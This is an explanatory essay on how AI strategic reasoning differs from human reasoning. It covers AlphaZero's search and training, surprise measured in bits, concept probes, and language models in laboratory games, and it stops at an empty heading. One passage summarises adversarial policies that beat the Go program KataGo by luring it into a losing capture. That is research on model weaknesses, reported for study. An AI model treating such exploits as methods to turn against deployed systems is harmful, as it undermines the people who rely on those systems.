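# Non-human-like strategic reasoning by AI: how it differs, what it is worth, and when to rely on it

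## How machines arrive at strategic choices

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions when the outcome depends on what other agents do or on uncertain future events. Chess players do it, as do generals planning campaigns and companies setting prices that rivals will respond to. Computer programs have beaten world champions at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016, and AI systems now also give advice in fields that have no fixed rules for deciding who has won. Much of what they propose is familiar, but some of it is not. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake.

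Reasoning is non-human-like when it leads to choices people would not make, or reaches them in a way people would not. The term does not imply that the reasoning is better or worse than a person's. "Superhuman" means performing better than the best people at a task, by any method. A chess program can beat every grandmaster with moves that grandmasters might also have chosen, while a program that moves at random is non-human-like but useless.

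How much a system's choices differ from human ones depends a good deal on how it was built. Game programs that learn by playing themselves and language models that learn from human writing are unlike people in different ways, so evidence about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

### Policy, value and search

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A chess player who nearly always recaptures after losing a piece has a policy, even if the player couldn't write it down. A value estimate is a number for how well a situation is likely to turn out. Search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing.

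Programmers have combined search with some way of scoring positions since computer chess began. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. For programs of Deep Blue's generation, strong players and programmers decided how much a safe king or a sound pawn structure was worth, and the machine applied their judgement to millions of positions a second.

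Self-play, in which a system trains by playing against copies of itself, changed where the judgement comes from. The opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the problems start easy and get harder as both improve. Plaat compares this to a school curriculum. AlphaGo's developers first trained it to imitate moves from human games, then improved it through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and AlphaZero extended the method from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

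### AlphaZero, step by step

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, is still the clearest case of a machine reaching strategic choices without human examples, and it is simple enough to follow in full. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) counts AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, among AlphaZero's descendants and traces some techniques in the Gemini language models to the same work.

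The system in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) is built around a neural network, a large adjustable formula whose settings, called weights, start out random. The network takes a board position as input and outputs a probability P for each legal move and a single value v, which estimates the final result on a scale where a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. The move probabilities, called the network's policy, rank the moves before the system looks ahead.

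Next comes the search. From the current position the program runs a series of simulations, 800 for each move during training. Every simulation walks down a tree of possible moves and replies, and at each branching point it takes the move with the highest score on this rule:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the branching point, and n is the number of those that took this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program uses the result to update every Q and n along the path.

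The second part of the rule adds a bonus for moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits a move and grows slowly while it visits others. Early on, P dominates, so the search mostly tries the moves the network rated highly. After enough simulations, Q dominates and the search settles on the moves that have led to good results.

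After the simulations, the program in training picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, which keeps the games varied. In a match, it plays the most visited move. Both sides play this way until the game ends, and the rules of chess or Go determine the result, z.

Silver and colleagues then train the network on these games by adjusting its weights to reduce (z − v)² − π · log P, where π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves the network's move probabilities towards the search's conclusions. The updated network guides the next games, which improves their searches, and the cycle repeats. In chess, training took 44 million games and about nine hours on thousands of specialised processors.

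*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) points out that the policy target for each position is available as soon as the search finishes, while the value target is not available until the game ends. Search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023); if the estimates are bad, the search will concentrate on bad moves.

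### An example of search overruling habit

Suppose a position offers a natural-looking move with a prior probability of 0.6 and an outlandish move with a prior of 0.001. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore every other move and hold c at 1.5. Values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and unvisited moves start at 0.50. The natural move turns out to be worth exactly 0.50.

At first the natural move wins every comparison. Its bonus is 0.9 · √N / (1 + n), against 0.0015 · √N for the outlandish move, which has no visits yet. Each visit to the natural move increases the divisor in its bonus, while the outlandish move's divisor stays at 1. The two scores meet when 1 + n reaches 600, so the search first visits the outlandish move near simulation 600. That number is the ratio of the two priors, 0.6 to 0.001. The constant c cancels out, so the result holds even if c rises slowly during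 a search, as *AlphaViT* (2024) notes it did in the original AlphaZero.

If the one simulation used on the outlandish move returns a value of 0.40, the search goes back to the natural move and does not try the outlandish one again until about simulation 20,000. If the value is 0.60 and stays there as the search goes deeper, the outlandish move scores about 0.62 against the natural move's 0.54, and the search uses every simulation on it for a long while.

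| Simulations so far | Visits to the natural move | Visits to the outlandish move | Share of the outlandish move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| 800 | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | about 900 | about 9,100 | 91% |

A program that stopped at 800 simulations and played its most visited move would still choose the natural one. But the network would learn from what the search found. The training target for the outlandish move would be 0.25, up from the 0.001 the network had given it, and retraining would push the network toward that target. In later games, the search would first try the move within a handful of simulations.

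In real positions, other moves also use up simulations, which would usually delay the first simulation of this move. But during training, the developers mix random noise into the starting probabilities so that the search may try any legal move. A single evaluation of 0.60 may also be wrong by chance. AlphaZero's search averages over many positions that can follow a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in the average.

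*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, includes snapshots of one AlphaZero search from a game against Stockfish, then a leading chess program. The snapshots were taken after a hundred simulations and at intervals up to a million. The search explored one pawn advance, c6, but eventually chose another, d5.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from searching ahead through possible moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured this on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, and with search it rated 5,185. AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than the chess engine Stockfish, about 60,000 a second against 60 million, yet in a 1,000-game match it won 155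 games and lost 6. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) suggests that superhuman ability may come from sheer computing power, from a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that people do not yet have. AlphaZero's record against Stockfish makes computing power alone a poor explanation.

### What self-play does to human habits

Silver and colleagues also trained a second Go network, with the same design as the self-taught AlphaGo Zero, to predict the moves of strong human players. It became better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves but was the weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy different in kind from human play.

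Self-play rewards any move that wins, whether or not it looks human, because nothing in the procedure refers to people. Where centuries of human practice had found strong moves, self-play tended to find them too. AlphaZero independently found the most common human chess openings and played them often during training. AlphaGo Zero found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that nobody had known.

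The method depends on conditions that wars and markets do not offer. AlphaZero knows the rules perfectly, can play out any line of moves without risk, and gets an indisputable result at the end. Even simulated combat has proved hard. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a layered system of learning agents built for military wargames. In initial tests, the full system did not improve performance.

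### Language models

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn strategy differently. Their developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and training adjusts the weights to make the token the writer used more probable. The result is a policy in the sense defined above, with tokens as its actions. Asked how to answer a naval blockade, a model at this stage will tend to continue with something like what people have written about blockades in histories, textbooks and thrillers. Learning to predict text therefore pushes the model strongly towards the habits people show in writing, where they may be bolder or wiser than when they have to decide.

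Developers then train the model on human ratings. People compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This also steers the model towards human patterns, but towards what people approve of, which is not quite the same as what they do. Raters may well favour an answer more patient or more flattering than any they would write themselves. They would probably rate a sound but strange plan poorly if they could not see why it was sound.

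When training rewards checkable success, the model attempts a task, an automatic check decides whether it succeeded, and training makes successful attempts more probable. The check ignores how a person would do the task, so this stage weakens the influence of human habits and can reward methods that no one has written down. Its use has grown quickly. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, said that more than half of the company's training work involved this kind of learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

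The pull varies by task because only some tasks have answers that can be checked. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) explains in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* that mathematics has known answers and code either runs or fails, whereas creative writing and research analysis usually have no single right answer. Advice on a diplomatic crisis clearly belongs in the second group. Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks may carry over to such advice, but the Scale AI executive saw "fundamental limitations" on how far that learning generalises. Human text and human ratings therefore probably shape a model's strategic advice more than they shape its mathematics.

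Reward also teaches a language model less precisely than search taught AlphaZero. In *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the simplest form of reward training has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens earned the right answer. AlphaGo's search proposed a better action at every move. Many language models write out their working before they answer, trying one plan and dropping it for another. The same token-by-token policy produces this text, though it can resemble search. This stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

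A few experiments apply self-play to language models. *ШІ вчиться міркувати, ставлячи запитання самому собі*, a Ukrainian news report, describes Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a model already trained on human text sets itself programming problems, solves them and checks the solutions by running the code. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) uses no human text at all. One model writes small programs that generate sequences of data, another learns to predict the sequences, and both start from random weights. The predictor got steadily better at natural data it had never trained on as the amount of computing used for self-play increased. This is a proof of concept, and the system is still far from being useful for strategic advice.

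The systems people consult are mostly language models, and by early 2026 some of the choices were grave. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, the US military used Claude during the January raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the military run its model Grok in classified systems. Kenneth Payne of King's College London told Axios that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, though nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos.

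## What makes a strategy or its reasoning non-human

A strategy or the reasoning behind it can differ from a human's in four ways. The strategy may consist of actions that people rarely take. The system may choose those actions through a process unlike human thought. It may represent the situation with concepts that people do not have. It may also make mistakes that people would not make. Each of these can occur more or less without the others, so an unusual move does not by itself show that the system thinks in an unusual way, though people often infer this.

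### Taking the four senses apart

In noughts and crosses, a program that plays out every possible continuation before each turn makes the same sound moves as a careful adult and uses the same concept, three in a row. Only its process is non-human, because no adult works through thousands of games before choosing a corner.

The numbers 1 to 9 can be written in the squares of a tic-tac-toe board so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Any three of these numbers that add up to 15 then form one of those lines. A player who has never noticed the lines, and just tries to collect three numbers that add up to 15, therefore wants the same squares as everyone else. This player may look no further ahead than other people and make no more mistakes, but thinks about the game with different concepts.

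Humans can also take unusual actions. Lee Sedol lost four of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016 but won the fourth thanks to move 78, which Google estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. He found it using a Go professional's training and concepts.

Errors that differ from human ones are harder to isolate, because a mistake is also an action and usually comes from the process or concepts behind it. The closest example is a weakness in KataGo, a Go program that even top professionals normally cannot beat. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how a Go expert on the research team beat KataGo by copying a method that the team's attacking programs had discovered. The expert built a small group of stones, lured KataGo into surrounding it, and then surrounded and captured KataGo's ring of stones. Beginners often lose surrounded groups, but a player strong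 enough to beat professionals would almost certainly have seen this capture coming.

### Fast, superhuman, random and irrational

Speed alone does not make reasoning non-human. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million chess positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, but it judged them by standards that people had written. A person could follow the same instructions, although at ten seconds a position, reproducing one second of Deep Blue's work would take about 63 years.

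A large enough difference in computing power can still change how a problem is best solved. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that people break problems into subgoals because they can't compute a full solution. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and a computer can look up the shortest solution in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and pass through stages such as completing one side. Griffiths explains some strange machine moves in Go the same way. Experts could not find the goal behind these moves because they had no particular goal, only a small expected advantage many moves later.

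Superhuman Go programs often choose the same moves as strong amateurs. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses positions from the middle of games between strong amateurs, all played by 2015, before anyone could study AlphaGo. The amateurs had chosen the same move as KataGo in 39.5% of these positions. With about 296 legal moves per position, random choices would match KataGo's 0.35% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be over moves of nearly equal worth, since KataGo's network, used without search, differs from the full program's choice in 26% of positions.

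Reasoning can be irrational and still be human-like. In one psychology problem, people read about Linda, a politically active woman, and many judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Heuristic Reasoning in AI*, gave a language model variants of the problem, with 100 trials of each. When they changed little more than Linda's name, the model never made the mistake. When they built new problems with the same logic, about who had written a paragraph, it made the mistake in 73% of trials on one version and 96% on another. The model had probably learned the right answer to the well-known problem, but also the human tendency to make this mistake, which showed on unfamiliar versions.

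### Surprise, measured in bits

Of the four senses, unusual action is the easiest to measure. Let p be the probability that a model of human play assigns to an action in a given situation. The action's surprise, in bits, is

surprise = −log₂ p

An action that people are certain to take scores 0 bits of surprise, one they take half the time scores 1, and every further halving of the probability adds another bit. The scores of successive moves add because their probabilities multiply, so the same measure works for a whole plan.

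In game 2 against Lee, AlphaGo's move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players are usually reluctant to play so early. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". That is log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of surprise, slightly more than 13 heads in a row from a fair coin. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played it about 30 times as often, so players were avoiding the move rather than just overlooking it.

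An estimate like this is difficult to check. Observing ten moves of that probability would take about 100,000 positions that each offered one. Even the more common moves are hard to predict. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), a program called Allie predicted the move a person had played 55.7% of the time, and an earlier program, Maia, did so 51.6% of the time. But because surprise is measured on a logarithmic scale, even a large error in the estimate changes it only modestly. If the true chance of move 37 was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, its surprise was still about 10 bits.

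The measure doesn't require millions of recorded games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports an experiment where participants watched part of a match in a game new to them and predicted the next moves. The researchers calculated the average log-probability of the moves actually played, which is the surprise measure with its sign reversed. Asking experienced people what they would do could provide a similar measure for a business or military decision, though a few dozen answers would be too few to distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

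### Where the measure fails

A high score does not indicate how good a move is or who made it. The table compares moves 37 and 78 with two invented cases: a beginner who gives away a queen for nothing, and a good opening move that a machine introduces and people later copy.

| Move | Model of human play | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Google's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
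| Lee's move 78 | Google's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Beginner gives away the queen | Grandmasters | 1 in 10,000 (invented) | 13.3 bits |
| The same blunder | Beginners | 1 in 50 (invented) | 5.6 bits |
| Machine's opening move | Professionals, before they copy it | 1 in 1,000 (invented) | 10.0 bits |
| The same opening move | Professionals, after they copy it | 1 in 4 (invented) | 2.0 bits |

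The beginner's blunder scores as high for surprise as move 37 because the model describes how grandmasters play. Random play also scores high. A player who picks uniformly at random from 296 legal moves averages at least 8.2 bits of surprise under any model of human play.

Comparing a move with the right group of players removes some of these false alarms. *Matilda* (2026) uses a version of KataGo's network that imitates people, and its users can set it to predict an amateur of a given rank or a professional of a given era. With a suitable rank setting, the beginner's blunder is no longer surprising. The era matters because a good move stops being surprising once people adopt it, as Go professionals did with many machine moves after 2016. A fair score therefore has to use players from the time when the move was new.

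Lee's move 78 would probably be unusual for any reference group, yet a human played it. Suppose 250 of the empty points on a Go board each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a person's next move. Together they would account for 2.5% of that person's turns, so the person would play one of these very unlikely moves about once every 40 turns. A single surprising move is therefore weak evidence of a non-human player. Play that remains both strong and highly surprising over many moves is much better evidence.

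### Value and a reason

An improbable action must also be good to count as a strategic idea. One way to measure this is to subtract the value of the move people would probably have chosen from the value of the surprising move. Both values must come from something more reliable than the system that proposed the move, such as a deeper search or many games continued from the position after each move. The beginner's blunder and nearly all random moves fail this test. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls move 37 exceptionally strong and uses it as the main example of knowledge that machines have and people lack. Winning the game afterwards is weaker evidence that a move was good, whether it was Lee's or AlphaGo's, because the opponent may have replied badly.

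Even a move that is both improbable and good could be a lucky accident. To credit the system with reasoning, we would need to identify a reason for the move and show that the system used it. In a program that searches, the reason may be a line of play, meaning the replies it examined and the values it found at the end. Researchers can test this by removing that line from the search. If the program still chooses the same move, the line was not the reason for its choice.

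The move alone can't settle the matter. On Google DeepMind's page about the match, Lee recalls thinking that AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until this move persuaded him that it was creative. The move may well have been creative, but AlphaGo was calculating probabilities all along, and the kind of search described in the previous section can find such a move on its own.

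### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero seems like the best place to find non-human concepts, because it was trained without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched its network for human concepts. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated familiar quantities for each, such as whether a player was in check or how safe the king was. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish, and the team wrote 116 others.

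They then ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the numbers that each layer produced. For every concept and layer, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers adjusted to predict the concept, and tested it on positions not used to fit it. If a weighted sum predicts king safety well, the network has already done most of the calculation by that layer. They repeated the procedure on copies of the network saved during training to find when each concept appeared.

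For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. By the end of training, they recovered a wide range of human concepts with good but imperfect accuracy. The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimates from the number of pieces on each side. The weight for each piece settled close to the value beginners learn, which is about five pawns for a rook and nine for a queen. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. He thought AlphaZero first got better at judging the value of pieces and later at understanding king safety.

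A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Stockfish's concept of imbalance, for example, describes the mix of pieces each side has. McGrath and colleagues could read it from the network's early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value estimate. To prove that a concept matters, researchers would have to alter it inside the network and see whether the chosen move changes.

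The method also finds only the concepts it looks for. As AlphaZero became stronger, its representation of threats first grew more like Stockfish's and then less. When the team broke the network's activity into components without human labels, most components in the later layers remained unexplained. Some of them may represent concepts that people lack, and Schut and colleagues later extracted a few such concepts that grandmasters could learn.

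AlphaZero quickly rediscovered common human openings. After about 25,000 training steps it adopted the two classic first moves, advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares. Against the king's pawn it soon put 80% of its probability on four replies, all standard among human players. But its first moves became less varied as it trained, while human first moves became more varied over the centuries. The entropy of AlphaZero's first moves, a measure of their variety, fell from 4.32 bits, when all 20 legal moves were about equally likely, to 2.86. For humans it rose from 0.33 bits in games recorded between 1400 and 1800 to 1.87 among top players at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues warn that the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner, so some of the contrast may come from the data.

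Separate training runs of AlphaZero also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now consider equally good. One is the Berlin defence, which people long thought slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it. Two runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 93% and 89%, while two others gave the alternative 89% and 86%. A grandmaster would consider any of these strong preferences reasonable in a human player.

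### Does different training lead to different reasoning?

The most general case for expecting machines to reason differently comes from Griffiths. In outline, it runs:

1. Minds develop ways of reasoning that suit the problems they face and the resources they have.
2. People have short lives, one brain each, and no means of copying what one brain has learned into another.
3. AI systems are much less subject to these limits.
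4. Many features of human thought, including subgoals, teaching and the ability to learn from a few examples, are ways of coping with the limits.
5. We should therefore expect AI systems to lack some of these features and to reason differently.

The best-established difference is in the resources available for learning. A person has well under a million hours to learn in a lifetime. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to talking continuously for more than 5,000 years. Game programs may also have different objectives from people. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides play as well as possible. A human player can instead set a trap for a tired opponent.

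The inference from different resources to different reasoning is weaker. A system that doesn't need subgoals may have them anyway. Language models could learn them from human writing, which is full of plans broken into stages because the people who wrote it had limited brains. Griffiths also expects machines to resemble people more when they face human limits, such as having to learn a new user's habits from a few examples.

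Critics of the argument can reply that the task matters more than the learner. If a hard problem has only a few good solutions, anything that solves it will end up with one of them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) similarly claims that as neural networks grow and learn more tasks, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the narrower case of two networks that solve the same hard task. Their representations should be very closely aligned if both solutions are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no unnecessary parts. The paper estimates, rather than proves, whether real networks are close to minimal.

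The evidence for broad convergence is in dispute. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that much of the apparent agreement came from the networks' width and depth. After a correction for this, networks still placed the same items close together, such as a cat and a lynx, but mostly no longer converged on one overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove real convergence. These studies compare networks with one another, and two networks could match perfectly while both differed from people.

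Evidence from AlphaZero supports each side on a different point. Chess players who misjudge the value of a queen tend to lose, and the self-taught program came to value it much as people do. But where two replies in the Ruy Lopez were about equally good, even identical programs came to prefer different ones. A shared task probably forces agreement only where mistakes seriously hurt results. It would force much less in war or diplomacy, where feedback is rare and hard to interpret.

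Language models also share with people the text they learn from, and comparisons of their reasoning with ours have found both similarities and differences. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), the questions on which the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the longest reasoning tended to be those that people got wrong. This is consistent with a shared mechanism, but the same questions could also be hard for two quite different mechanisms. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared people and models with an exact optimal strategy. The best models drew conclusions from evidence at least as well as people, but were worse at choosing which evidence to sample. Longer reasoning made their strategies more like people's.

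*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering 192,000 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 from people thinking aloud. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from a goal or checking a step. The models used nearly all of them, but not in the same way as people. They most often began building a solution before they had worked out what the problem was, and they monitored themselves differently. When people were going wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on their own uncertainty, whereas the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. Stated reasoning is only indirect evidence of how a model or person reached an answer, but it is direct evidence of what the reader of an adviser's reasoning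 sees. A reader who looks for hesitation, as they would with a colleague, may therefore find no sign of it when a model is wrong.

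## How language models play laboratory games differently from people

Economists and psychologists have used simple games for decades to study how people reason about one another, so there are good records of human play to compare with a language model's. Most comparisons show differences, but it is harder to tell whether a model is using a different process or the same process with different settings, as when one person thinks two steps ahead and another thinks four.

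Part of the difficulty is the method. Researchers often describe human play with a formula that has a few adjustable parameters, such as how quickly a player forgets old results. If they fit the same formula to a machine's choices, they will get a value for every parameter, whatever process produced those choices. They can then show that the machine's values differ from people's, but they can't show that it uses a different process unless they also try formulas that weren't designed with people in mind.

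### Guessing a fraction of the average

In the beauty contest game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest that readers won by picking the faces other readers liked best.

If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the average will be 33 and the best guess is 22. Each further step multiplies the guess by two-thirds, giving 15, then 10 and eventually 0. Researchers call a player who takes k steps a level-k player, so 33 is level 1 and 22 is level 2. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own number. But 0 is a bad guess against people who stop after a step or two.

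In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested five language models, all since superseded, on 16 versions of the game that people had played in earlier experiments. Each model answered each version 50 times. For the six versions with an exact human average, 28 of the 30 model averages were lower than the human one. An article from the researchers' own institution, HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, says the models overestimate how logically people play and often lose by playing "too smart".

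The models never played against people, so the experiment doesn't show that they would lose. But we can estimate how close their guesses would have come to the winning number by using results from a 1995 experiment by the economist Rosemarie Nagel. When the target was two-thirds of the average, students' guesses averaged 36.7, so the winning number was about 24.5. When the target was half the average, their guesses averaged 27.1, and the winning number was about 13.5.

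| Player | Average guess, target one-half | Distance from 13.5 | Average guess, target two-thirds | Distance from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 27.1 | 13.5 | 36.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 6.9 | 22.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 4.4 | 14.9 | 9.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 21.7 |

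The models overestimated the students in most cases, but their average guesses were usually better than the students' own. Only Llama's was worse, and only in the two-thirds game. A model with a better average guess would still often lose, because in a group of 18 at least one student will often be closer. The instructions told each model that it had the same intelligence and education as its opponents, so a low guess may partly be a failure to imitate a student.

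*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) counted how often newer models won when entered in 1,000 cases from recorded beauty contests between people. It gave the models the averages from earlier rounds. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, each won 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, won 16%, and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. An average player in a group of n wins about one time in n, so 17% would be above average among ten players but below average among four.

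The same benchmark offers weak evidence that very low guesses reduce a model's chance of winning. In a separate task, Huang and colleagues collected first-round guesses from each model and measured how far, on average, those guesses would have to move to match people's. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the distance was exactly 35.5. Always guessing 0 would give a distance equal to the average human guess, so these two models probably guessed 0, or close to it, nearly every time. They and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was almost as far from people, won between 8% and 11% of their contests. Three Claude models, at distances of about 20, won between 15% and 17%. Other differences between the models could also explain the gap, and guessing more like people did not guarantee more wins. Llama 3.3 was closer to people than any of these models and won 6%.

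The models' written explanations suggest that they differ from people in degree. In the study by Alekseenko and colleagues, GPT-4o sorted all 4,000 explanations and put about 80% of them in categories with a limited number of reasoning steps, like the sequence 50, 33, 22. Theorists describe people's reasoning in the same way, but with fewer steps. In the two-player game, two-thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number, so the lower number wins and 0 can't lose. None of the models' explanations made this point, a failure that *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) highlights. Most people miss it too. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of an audience at academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

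Studies disagree on whether models reason more deeply than people. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, the model players reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below typical human results. Model size may explain some of the disagreement. When Alekseenko and colleagues compared Llama models in the two-thirds game, the smallest model's guesses averaged 53 and the largest's about 18.

### Beliefs about the opponent

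A low guess could mean that a model thinks its opponents are clever, or that it gives the textbook answer from memory without thinking about them. In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by separating three things: what a player believes the other will do, how it evaluates each action given that belief, and what it then chooses. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now several generations old.

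They first fixed each model's belief about its opponent by telling it how many steps of reasoning the opponent would take, then checked whether the model chose the best reply. Because the beauty contest is in many textbooks, they also wrote a new game with no story, in which each player picks one of six letters and a grid gives the payoffs. Most of the models could find the best reply at fairly deep levels of reasoning in both the new game and the familiar ones, which is good evidence against memorisation. Many of the mistakes in the beauty contest were arithmetic errors.

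The researchers then let the models form their own beliefs about their opponents. When told they were playing the beauty contest against humans, five of the eight models reasoned to level 2 most often. In a two-thirds game that means guessing 22, close to the 24.5 that would have won against Nagel's students. When told they were playing experts or copies of themselves, most guessed 0. At least some models can therefore reasonably estimate how many steps ahead people reason, and act on that estimate.

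The models behaved more oddly in a game where two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, to which the best reply is 20. Because no number is the best reply to itself, players in equilibrium choose at random among the numbers from 15 to 20. The models picked one or a few numbers again and again, often at the ends of the range. Making their word choice more random barely changed this.

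Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli regard these habits as new rules of thumb, distinct from known human biases. But their study had no human participants, and asking one model the same question a hundred times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking a hundred people.

More recent tests use stronger models but still include no human players. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two other models against artificial opponents at ten levels of reasoning. Depending on the condition, the model either reads a description of the opponent's reasoning or has to infer the level from past actions. *GENSTRAT* (2026) has models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, play one another in 50 newly generated games. Designs like these can measure how well the latest models reason about an opponent,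 but not whether they reason as people do.

People still had the advantage in a richer game at the end of 2025. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. More than 200 people submitted a plan, and every plan played every other. The best human plan put 13, 17, 21, 21 and 13 trips into five states and only 15 into the other four together. Against an even split of about 11 trips per state, it wins five states to four. When plans from popular language models were included, people still took the top ten places.

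Dagaev and colleagues found that the models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped than people's, and that reasoning beyond the right depth brought no clear advantage. The human entrants had volunteered for a strategy contest, and many had studied mathematics, computing or economics, so they were probably better at strategy than most people.

### Rock-paper-scissors

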